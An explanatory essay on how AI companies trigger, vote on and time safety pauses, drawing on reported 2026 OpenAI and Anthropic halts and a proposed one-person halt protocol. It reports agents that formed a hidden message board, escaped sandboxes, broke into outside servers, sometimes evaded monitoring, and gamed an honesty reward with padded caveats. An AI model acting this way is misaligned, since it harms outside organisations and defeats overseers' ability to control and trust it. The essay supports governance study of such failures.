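# How an AI company could decide collectively to pause or change course for safety: triggers, votes, waiting periods and how they fail

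## Pauses, pivots and who can order them

A small number of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Since 2023 these companies have been publishing safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test their models for, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and the protections they will put in place if a model has them. Most of a framework is technical, but a shorter part sets out who reads the test results, who decides what to do about them, and what happens to the work in the meantime. This procedure for group decisions matters most when someone inside the company thinks that a training run or a release has become too dangerous to continue.

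Any procedure for pausing or changing course has to make clear who can stop the work, on what grounds, and whether the stop would hold. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) ask who can actually halt training, deployment or a running AI agent, and whether the halt would survive if competitors carried on. They do not count people who can only recommend a stop, request a delay or publish concerns, and they regard a stop power that nobody has used or tested as only a claim. This standard is harsh, but almost any company could meet a softer one, because it is easy to appoint somebody whose job is to warn.

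A company's rules can give a person or group formal authority to order a stop, but making the stop hold in practice, for instance against a chief executive who disagrees with it, also requires effective authority. Outsiders can read about formal authority in the published frameworks, but they learn about effective authority mostly from what happens in a crisis.

### What the words mean

A pause is a temporary halt to named activities, and its effect depends largely on which activities the company names. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (November 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Such a pause does not by itself stop anyone from training a model or using it inside the company. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training. It suspended about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training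 by trial and reward) and put its largest planned run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

A pivot is a lasting change in what the company is trying to do, such as moving most of its researchers from making models more capable to making them safer. Unlike a pause, which people expect to end, a pivot lasts until someone decides to reverse it, and by then the company has moved its teams and computers to other work.

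Anthropic's chief executive has described the grounds for a drastic change of course but not a procedure for one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly out of a belief that companies can build AI safely. "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop," Amodei adds. It is unclear who "we" are. A change of mind by the chief executive might be enough, or the board or most of the research staff might have to change their minds too. It is also unclear how long they could argue, or whether training would continue while they did.

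A trigger is an event or finding that obliges the company to begin deciding, or to decide, whether to pause or pivot. The default is what happens to the work until the company decides, or if it never does. Stock exchanges set both in advance. When prices move past a set level, trading stops, so no official has to decide to stop it during a panic.

"Threshold" has two easily confused meanings in this field. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model at which a company's policy requires a set response. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking if it can, given suitable tools and access, find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model at that level. A voting threshold is the number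 or share of voters who must agree before a decision takes effect. Before a rocket launch, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, controllers ask every station in turn and one "no-go" holds the rocket, so the voting threshold for stopping a launch is one.

### Five choices and an invented warning

Whoever writes a procedure has to choose the trigger, the decision-makers, the voting rule, the time allowed and the default. Suppose, for example, that a company is training a new model. On a Friday evening, an engineer reads the logs of a routine coding exercise and finds that the model used a stray password to log in to a server outside its test environment.

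Under the company's rules, any unauthorised access to an outside system is a trigger, so the engineer's report starts the decision process without anyone's permission. If the trigger had been "a serious safety concern", the engineer would first have had to persuade a manager that the concern was serious, and the manager might have put off the discussion.

A panel of five makes the decision: the heads of safety, security, research and product, and one board member. The company could instead have left it to the executives in charge of the training run, who know the most about it but have a deadline to meet, or to the whole staff, most of whom have no deadline at stake but have never seen the logs.

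The panel has a deliberation period of 72 hours to gather evidence and argue before a decision is due. Engineers need some of that time to find out whether the model searched for the password or whether the exercise contained a misleading instruction. The rules also set a waiting period, a fixed time that must pass before the next step, whatever anyone decides. Here it is 24 hours between a vote to resume and the restart, which gives a worried member time to call the rest of the board.

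By default, the run stops as soon as the report comes in and stays stopped until the panel votes to resume. A company that found this too expensive could instead use a provisional halt, a short stop that takes effect at once and lapses unless someone more senior extends it. If the panel fails to meet, the run stays stopped under the default but restarts automatically when a provisional halt lapses.

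On Monday evening, three of the five members want to resume training and two do not. Resuming requires four votes, so the run stays stopped. With the same five opinions, a simple majority rule would let training resume. If training instead continued by default and stopping it required four votes, the run would never have been interrupted, because only two members want to stop.

A high voting threshold protects whatever the default is. Requiring four-fifths to agree makes a company cautious only if work has already stopped when the vote begins. If a company requires broad agreement before a pause, it matters whether the model is still being trained or used while people try to reach that agreement.

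The panel can restart a dangerous run (a missed stop) or hold back a safe one (a false stop). A false stop loses the company time and money, perhaps to a less careful competitor. Rules that make one error rarer usually make the other more common, so none of this settles which rule is best. A higher authority may also be able to override the panel, either by continuing despite a stop or by stopping despite approval. If the chief executive can restart the run without giving anyone a reason, the panel's decisions are only advice.

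### Who holds the power on paper

OpenAI has two documents, the *Preparedness Framework*, which is its own policy on severe risks, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which covers much of the same ground to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Anthropic's main document is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on a page last updated on December 2. Google DeepMind has revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* since the February 2025 edition, so the councils in that edition may no longer have quite the same roles.

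As of December 2026, the formal powers to halt training or release are as follows.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who oversees | Can anyone outside management bind the chief executive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders | OpenAI's leadership | Safety and Security Committee of the board | Yes, for releases: the committee can order a halt under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general |
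| Anthropic | Internal experts, with comments from staff and sometimes outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | In one situation: both bodies must approve the risk report if the case for going ahead leans heavily on the risks other companies already create |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025 edition) | Staff who prepare the response plan and the safety case | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council | AGI Safety Council, by periodic review | The framework contains no such power |

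At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews whether a model's safeguards are good enough. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approving deployment, doing more evaluation or strengthening the protections, and the leadership makes the final decision. A model at the lower of OpenAI's two capability thresholds, High, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the higher threshold, Critical, also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it, so only a finding of Critical can hold up training.

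OpenAI's default is stricter for release than for internal work. Under its May 2026 framework, OpenAI does not release a model whose remaining risk is too high until further measures have reduced that risk. The framework states only that continued development and internal use "may be approved". It does not name an approver, and it refers to an appendix of the older framework.

The Safety and Security Committee is the part of this structure outside management. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The *Preparedness Framework* describes the committee's role only as oversight, but under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, it can require safety measures, including a halt to a release, even when the company's own thresholds would allow the release. This power binds the chief executive but covers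 only releases, not training runs.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates from December 2023, according to The Next Web. Two weeks later it was still applying the existing framework to Astra, and it does not appear to have published a successor by early December. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team behind the framework in July, along with OpenAI's reply that the team remains.

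Anthropic's procedure is based on a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Internal experts draft it and colleagues criticise it. Then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about training and deployment. The policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the two. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards. Anthropic (2026) states that the Trust's members are independent of management and hold no equity in the company.

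The exception is what the policy calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risks that other companies' models already impose. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. This is the only point at which the policy requires approval from people outside management. It is well chosen, because a company under commercial pressure will be drawn to the argument that others are doing it anyway.

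The approval requirement has two weaknesses. First, someone has to judge whether the argument played a major role, and under the policy the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about interpretation. That officer is one of the two people whose decision the board would be checking. Second, the approval applies to the report rather than to each model, so Anthropic can start using a model internally between reports and explain in the next one how it reached that decision.

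Anthropic has also changed its grounds for stopping. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Since February 2026, its firm commitments to delay have depended on competitors. They apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have dramatically sped up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it must delay until it matches their precautions.

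A third case falls between those two: several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. The policy does not require Anthropic to delay anything in that case. The company says it would "strongly consider" a pause in situations outside its commitments, and the pause of November 2026 seems to have been discretionary in this way, since Amodei described the company's steps that month as voluntary and unilateral. The uncovered case still matters, because Anthropic rewrote the policy after judging that a race against developers with weak protections was likely enough to prepare for.

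### Staff have a voice but no vote

None of the three frameworks gives employees a binding vote on a pause. A company could have an unpublished internal arrangement, but there is no public sign of one.

Employees do have information and a way to complain, and Anthropic's policy is more detailed than OpenAI's on both. Staff comments on a draft Risk Report go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and then to the board and the Trust. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and other staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. Until July 2026, all of these employees received the full version. Any employee may report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously and choose among several recipients, and the board receives a summary of these reports every quarter. OpenAI lists "employee escalation" as one of several ways it may learn of a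 safety incident. An engineer at either company can therefore raise a concern that reaches its leadership, but even hundreds of engineers who want to stop have no more formal power than one.

### How outside raters scored the frameworks

The most detailed independent assessment comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

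The median score for risk governance, which includes decision-making, challenge and board oversight, was 20%. The raters calculated that a company matching its best competitor on every governance criterion would score 75%. That 55-point gap was the widest in any category. The raters suggest this may be because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while the science of measuring AI risk is still being developed. If so, the low scores are hard to excuse, because a company can write down who has the power to stop a training run without waiting for a research breakthrough.

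Most companies had not written down who could order a pause. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies' frameworks and found that most qualify major steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". They also found it unclear who has the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion because it has a Responsible Scaling Officer, and three others scored 25% for mentioning something similar. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, who in a bank would check whether staff had followed the procedure.

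The raters scored written commitments, so a company that behaves well but writes little scores badly. They acknowledge that the scoring involves judgment. The study dates from December 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's May 2026 framework. Among later changes, the Trust's new power to approve Anthropic's outside reviewers would probably raise a score, while the loss of the unconditional commitment to pause would probably lower one.

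The vague wording also matters legally, because California now requires large AI developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate them. What counts as a violation is unsettled, but a statement that a company "may consider" halting training is much harder to violate than a promise to halt under stated conditions.

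## Escalation triggers: how a warning sign reaches a decision

A promise to halt dangerous work has no effect until something triggers it and somebody recognises the trigger. OpenAI's record from May to October 2026 is the fullest public evidence of how this works in practice, because the company published a detailed account of its own failure. Its staff saw signs of trouble in late May, but the company did not shut down the models concerned until late July. It halted work several more times in August and September, for various reasons.

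### Four kinds of trigger

Safety frameworks rely mostly on test results that cross a capability threshold. This trigger can work before any harm occurs, but it misses models that are dangerous because of how they behave rather than how capable they are. A research prototype did most of the damage in OpenAI's July incident. It was comparable in scale to an existing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had rated Sol High rather than Critical for hacking, so if the prototype was about as capable as Sol, the capability thresholds would not have delayed its training.

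An incident is harder to dispute than a test score, and it can serve as a trigger even if nobody predicted it. But the warning comes only after the damage, and someone still has to notice it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic learned of this only when it reviewed old test transcripts, about 141,000 by Rosenbacke and colleagues' count, after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident.

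Automated monitoring can raise an alert within minutes and at any hour. But it covers only the work where the company has switched it on, and a person may dismiss the alert. Before July, OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in the evaluations where the incident took place. A capable model may also be able to evade monitoring, as Astra sometimes did in tests that pushed it to, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

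A person's judgement can catch problems that nobody thought to write a test or alarm for. But a worried engineer may have no way to reach anyone who can stop the work, or may reach that person and fail to persuade them. For example, judgement failed in this way at OpenAI in May and succeeded there in September.

### From May to July: warnings without a halt

In the spring of 2026 OpenAI was training models to work as agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated computers that often had no permitted internet access. On May 12 an agent that lacked a file left a note asking for it in an internal store of software packages, where other agents could read it. Others began to do the same, and the store became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had intended. By May 26 agents were also using a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around that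 date an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, but no halt followed.

On June 27 a security tool raised an alert about agents probing the company's internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They concluded that the agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route through the network. This diagnosis was largely right, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

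A week later the agents' traffic put the package store out of action. Responders then found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. They took the store offline, fixed the security holes they knew about and rebuilt it, and on July 7 OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the message board existed or what it meant, although one team had seen it in May and responders had identified it in June. The repairs to the package store did not address the models' behaviour, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

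Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and ran their own code on 41 of its servers. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's investigators did not find that its agents were probably responsible until after another alert on July 19. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20. By July 23 it had reported shutting down all work using that family of research models, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

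A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly has also examined the delay. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary of its findings, engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, a lag of about eight weeks. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but wrote "should have" in a blog post published the same day.

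By July 5, a team had noticed something wrong, an alarm had gone off and a service had failed. Three of the four kinds of trigger had operated in some form, but none led anyone to stop the models. Perhaps staff had the authority to stop them but misjudged the danger, since attacks by agents might not have looked alarming during a hacking test. OpenAI has not published enough about the June 27 decision to settle this, but its planned remedies suggest that the rules were part of the problem. The company is listing the model behaviours that staff must escalate, graded by severity, and specifying which teams must respond and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

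The technical report also notes that agents can misbehave in ways that fit neither "safety incident" nor "security incident", so the people who understand the behaviour may not receive the alert. In early July, OpenAI opened a security incident and responded with a security repair.

### "Cannot rule out"

The next trigger was a capability measurement. On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded from expert assessments and several days of tests that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which had played no part in the July incident. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI attributed the conclusion only to "us" and has not said whether the Safety Advisory Group advised the leadership first.

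OpenAI acted on August 7, before it had established that Astra met the Critical threshold. This put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to continue, so doubt favoured stopping. Who bears that burden matters only while the evidence is mixed, which for Astra lasted 25 days. On September 1 OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical. By then Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws and done well on a fresh set of 20, which the company assembled in case the model had seen the older ones in training. In expert-led tests it had also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack. If OpenAI had waited for this proof of danger, its stricter controls would have started more than three weeks later.

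How likely danger must be before a company should stop depends on how bad each possible error would be. Suppose a company loses 1 unit if it stops when the model is safe and 19 units if it continues when the model is dangerous. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected loss is 1 − *p* from stopping and 19*p* from continuing. These are equal when *p* is 1/20, so this company should stop whenever it thinks the chance of danger is above 5%. Waiting until danger is more likely than not would make sense only if continuing with a dangerous model were no worse than stopping with a safe one.

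Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would stop everything, because no test can completely rule out a dangerous ability. OpenAI must accept some level of doubt, since it rated earlier models High and carried on, but it does not appear to have published that level. Without a number, anyone who wants to continue can argue that the remaining doubt is small enough this time. OpenAI's leaders would hear that argument, and they also have to worry about the release schedule.

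### The two-week pause and the run left on hold

The pause that attracted the most attention was broader than the one on August 7. Right after the July incident, OpenAI had halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed these runs one at a time to decide which could resume. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed the two-week halt to reinforcement learning on models meant for release and the hold on its largest planned run in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused development over safety. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

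The trigger for this pause is unclear. The August 18 announcement gives two reasons, the Hugging Face incident and the finding about Astra. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", yet on September 1 it described the two weeks as a pause after that incident to harden its training systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made it sound like a judgement call. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that he wrote that the company had always said it would act "if we felt" that capabilities were outstripping safety. Which account is right affects what an outsider would watch for to predict the next pause.

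OpenAI resumed most of the interrupted reinforcement learning after it had strengthened its sandboxes, tested them by attacking them, and extended its monitoring. Many Astra workloads stayed paused for longer while engineers moved them to more secure systems, starting with those used for safety research. The company wanted evidence from smaller runs about how the models behaved before resuming the largest one. It restarted that run on August 28, "after the new safety and security requirements were put in place", while still holding back some smaller experiments.

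The published evidence for the restart is thin. OpenAI reported that in a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never tried. But the test measured the existing Astra, and the paused runs were meant to produce future versions. The only published support for the security of the new environment is the company's own statement. Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a Chinese news report on the pause, writes that some online commenters asked what evidence outsiders could inspect, and others suspected that laboratories might start citing safety to explain away training runs that had gone badly. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did so, but the suspicion is difficult to answer when a company does not publish its restart conditions.

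Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause and argued that a laboratory should take enough time to meet a reasonable safety bar instead of delaying for a fixed period. That is consistent with how OpenAI treated its largest run. It also means that whoever decides when the bar has been met determines how long the pause lasts.

### The 30-minute rule

Along with the pause, OpenAI announced a rule for responding to alerts. Software monitors models during training, testing and tool use, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of it detecting something worrying. If the software identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who have a further 30 minutes to investigate. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show in that time that the alert is false.

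This rule applies the "cannot rule out" reasoning with much less time to decide. Nobody has to prove that the model is doing harm, and a team that is still unsure when the time runs out should pause. The rule would probably have changed the outcome on June 27, if the alert had counted as severe enough. The responders that day established that the alert was genuine but concluded that the evaluation could continue. Under the new rule, a genuine alert leads to a pause even if staff believe the activity is harmless.

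Work continues by default during the investigation, so a model could run for about an hour after the software first detects a problem, even if OpenAI meets both of its time targets. The pause also depends on people. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described it as automatic, but OpenAI's wording is that teams "are expected to pause the activity". In late August the company was still building a way to shut down evaluations when nobody answers the page, and until that exists, an evaluation will keep running if the page goes unanswered.

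According to OpenAI, its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, which would have been plenty of time with a 30-minute limit. However, OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, and it had improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour while investigating the incident. The monitors might take longer to detect a different kind of misbehaviour. The monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it watches, so the company will always be tempted to exempt work that seems low-risk.

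### The further delays of September

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again less than three weeks after releasing Astra on September 3, and less than a month after restarting its largest run on the basis of new security requirements. The trigger was a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had also disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorisation. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The episode shows that the new requirements had not closed off every route to the internet, but it does not prove that they failed, because it is not clear whether the model involved was running under them.

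On September 28 OpenAI delayed the release of an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company was not satisfied with how it balanced that persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". People's judgement was enough to delay this release, since no breach had forced the decision and no public threshold appears to have required it.

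OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on October 23. By then it had tightened its security controls and barred internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

The table below sets out what started each decision and who is known to have made it.

| Date (2026) | Trigger | What happened to the work | Who decided |
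|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team's observation | It continued | No decision recorded |
| June 27 | Automated alert | The evaluation continued | On-call staff advised against a stop |
| July 5–7 | Service failure and alert | Package store taken offline, evaluations restarted | Responders handled the repair; approval of the restart not disclosed |
| July 20–25 | Automated alert, then a confirmed incident | ExploitGym blocked, research model shut down | Not disclosed; teams reported to executives |
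| August 6–7 | Measured capability | Astra work below the new security standard paused | Not disclosed |
| July–August | Incident and measured capability | Two weeks of reinforcement learning paused, largest run held until August 28 | Not disclosed |
| Late September | Incident | Training of the most advanced models paused until October | Not disclosed |
| September 28 | Researchers' concerns | GPT-6.1 Astra release delayed | Not disclosed; head of safety systems explained it |

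The on-call staff in June, who favoured continuing, are the only people whose role in a particular decision to stop or continue is public. OpenAI has disclosed reasons for every halt, but not who made the final decision, whether anyone disagreed, or whether the board's Safety and Security Committee took part. The record is therefore much better evidence about triggers than about voting.

### Anthropic's quieter halts

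Anthropic also paused some of its work that summer, but did not disclose this until a post dated August 31, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which became news the next day. It had paused outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It had also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. The triggers were the three incidents from its transcript review and a separate one reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Anthropic had begun the review because OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own.

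The evaluations resumed after Anthropic built software to block escape attempts and moved its high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes. Outside testers had to agree to precautions, such as checking before each test that the sandbox has no internet connection. Most reinforcement learning had restarted by August 31, but some environments still needed human review and others needed better monitoring software. Anthropic gave clearer restart conditions than OpenAI did for its largest run, perhaps because conditions are easier to set for one training environment than for a whole model. Like OpenAI, Anthropic did not say who had decided.

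In mid-August, when some of these halts were probably still in force, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* pointed out the contrast. The statement and the halts are compatible, since Anthropic had paused certain environments, not a whole model. But anyone relying on the statement would have thought that nothing had been paused.

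The same post described two earlier interventions that no incident had forced. In February, staff noticed that a model in training was addressing notes to an imaginary reviewer and padding its answers with caveats to earn a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and restarted from a point before the habit had formed. In April, it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems. A backlog of unchecked work is an unusual but useful trigger because a company can measure it before anything goes wrong.

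Anthropic also admitted that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags from its monitoring software as false positives, so flawed training environments stayed in use for longer than they should have. The company has since been tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. OpenAI's 30-minute rule could fail in the same way, because it lets work continue if staff are sure that an alert is false.

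### Should a company fix its triggers in advance?

Commenting on both companies' pauses, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not only ad hoc decisions to slow down. The usual way to make such decisions predictable is to write down the triggers beforehand, as stock exchanges do for trading halts. The argument for doing so assumes that people judge better beforehand than under pressure, that they can describe the danger before it arrives, and that the company will obey the rule when it applies.

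The first premise is plausible because someone deciding whether to interrupt a training run knows that stopping will waste money and annoy colleagues today, while the harm from continuing is uncertain and may fall on somebody else. The June 27 decision fits this pattern, although nobody has shown that pressure was the reason for it.

A rule made in advance can stop the work and open a decision about restarting, which is left to the people handling the crisis. They know far more than whoever wrote the rule. OpenAI wrote most of its framework years before Astra existed, while the researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra had the model in front of them, and their judgement under pressure seems to have been good. Stopping first also removes much of that pressure, because the model is idle while they argue. The drawback is more false stops.

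The events of May count against the second premise. Nobody at OpenAI had written a rule about agents leaving each other notes in a package store, and it is hard to imagine that anyone would have. A list of forbidden behaviours will always omit some that nobody foresaw, and testing does not reliably find them either. Anthropic acknowledged in September that identifying a model's most concerning behaviours before release "remains challenging".

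The most practical lesson of the record seems to be that a rule can name the boundary instead of the behaviour. A rule triggered by "any unauthorised access to the internet" would have covered what the team saw in late May, even if nobody had foreseen the message board. But models often probe the limits of their sandboxes, so such a rule could trigger shutdowns daily, and staff would soon look for ways round it. When Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations, it found no model that had broken out of a sandbox, but it did find several badly configured sandboxes that models had exploited. Severity levels help reduce the number of shutdowns, provided that contact with an outside system always counts as severe. Some dangers will cross no boundary, so a company also needs a trigger that relies on somebody's judgement.

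The third premise is the weakest, because a company that writes its own rule can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic did this to its promise to pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* recounts Anthropic's argument that a careful developer who stops alone may leave the world less safe. OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework 11 days after Astra set off the framework's strictest trigger.

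Still, OpenAI did act on that trigger, even though it had not yet proved that Astra met the threshold. A written rule also gives some protection because, to carry on, the company has to break a published commitment or change it in public, rather than make an ordinary business decision that nobody outside will hear about. But the August pause was not a severe test of that protection. Altman said at the time that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, and Astra was on sale within four weeks of the August 7 announcement. No AI company has yet had to obey a trigger that would delay it by a year.

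## A halt that one person can order

It is unclear whether the OpenAI team that noticed agents on the internet in late May 2026 could have stopped them without asking anyone. A provisional halt settles that question in advance by letting one employee stop the work at once, though only more senior people can extend the halt. The employee need not win a vote or prove the danger is real, and a false alarm should set the company back hours rather than weeks.

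### From one engineer to the board

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a procedure that lets one person order a halt. The procedure is for a hypothetical project in which the US government takes over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work.

The procedure starts when a member of the technical staff suspects an extreme and imminent danger. For example, the model might be trying to break out of its training environment, or might have become persuasive enough to manipulate the people overseeing it. The staff member, however junior, has the authority to halt the training run immediately.

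The staff member calls a single point of contact, who stops the run as instructed. Stopping a run is technically simple, and most of the delay would come from collecting permissions, so the protocol requires only one call. Senior staff take turns as the contact and do not interact with the model while on duty, because it might talk them out of stopping it.

Within about an hour, the staff member sends a report justifying the halt to two teams. One checks that the project follows its own safety rules, and the other estimates the project's current level of risk. If the threat looks credible, the report goes to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours. If nobody has resolved the concern by then, the board decides whether to resume training or extend the halt. Longer halts need approval from more senior people.

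Before training resumes, the technical teams must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that continuing would not create an intolerable risk. It must include a plan for emergencies that arise once the model is in use inside the project. The board must then approve the restart by a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse also warns against rushing to fix the model's bad behaviour, because this can reinforce the problem, for instance by teaching the model to deceive.

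The rules for extending a halt and for ending one conflict if read literally. An extension needs senior approval, so a halt that nobody extends should lapse. But resuming work needs a safety case, which nobody could write in an hour and which, as Hastings-Woodhouse concedes, may be impossible for very advanced models. A halt that nobody extends can therefore neither continue nor end. The simplest repair is to require a safety case only after a senior body has extended the halt. A mistaken alarm would then stop work for only an hour, and no junior employee acting alone could stop it for several months.

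An hour is a demanding limit, but governments have met similar ones. In 1959 the United States set up CRITIC, a system for sending urgent security warnings to top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one, according to a declassified report that Hastings-Woodhouse cites. The State Department still holds drills in which staff try to deliver a simulated warning in under ten minutes. An AI company could hold similar drills by ringing its contact at three in the morning and timing how long the run takes to stop.

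### What would change in a company

In the government project, Congress would give the board, made up of technical experts, legal power to approve or forbid training. No AI company's board has that role today. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release but not a training run, and Anthropic's board and Trust approve a risk report in only one situation. At either company, the chief executive, who is also responsible for the release schedule, would therefore probably decide whether to extend a halt. The two teams that read the engineer's report would also work for the chief executive.

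A company could leave the final decision to a board committee whose members agree to be reachable at night. Rosenbacke and colleagues would go further and let only an independent outside body extend an emergency stop. They propose this for stops ordered by a supervisor placed inside the company, but the rule could also apply to stops ordered by an engineer.

Competition also matters more for a company than for a single national project, which can set its thresholds for pausing without worrying that a less careful domestic rival will overtake it. Rivals are unlikely to gain much from a one-hour halt, so competitive pressure mainly affects the decision to extend it.

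The protocol covers training runs, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. A company would also have to let staff halt evaluations and internal agents, and specify which jobs each halt stops.

Even so, the protocol might not have helped in May, because engineers did not realize until July how significant their observations were. Someone allowed to act only when they suspect an "extreme and imminent" danger would probably have let the agents carry on. The bar for a provisional halt should be much lower, because the halt does so little harm.

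In the earlier example of a company weighing its losses, stopping safe work lost 1 unit and continuing dangerous work lost 19, so the company should stop if the chance of danger was above 5%. Suppose a provisional halt loses only 0.01 units if the run is safe, and that senior staff, once alerted, would keep a dangerous run stopped. If *p* is the chance of danger, the expected loss is 0.01(1 − *p*) from halting and 19*p* from continuing. These are equal when *p* is about 0.0005, so an engineer should halt the run if the chance of danger is above about 1 in 1,900. If senior staff restart dangerous runs half the time, the halt prevents about half as much loss, and the chance of danger needed to justify it roughly doubles.

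### What happens when a Toyota worker pulls the cord

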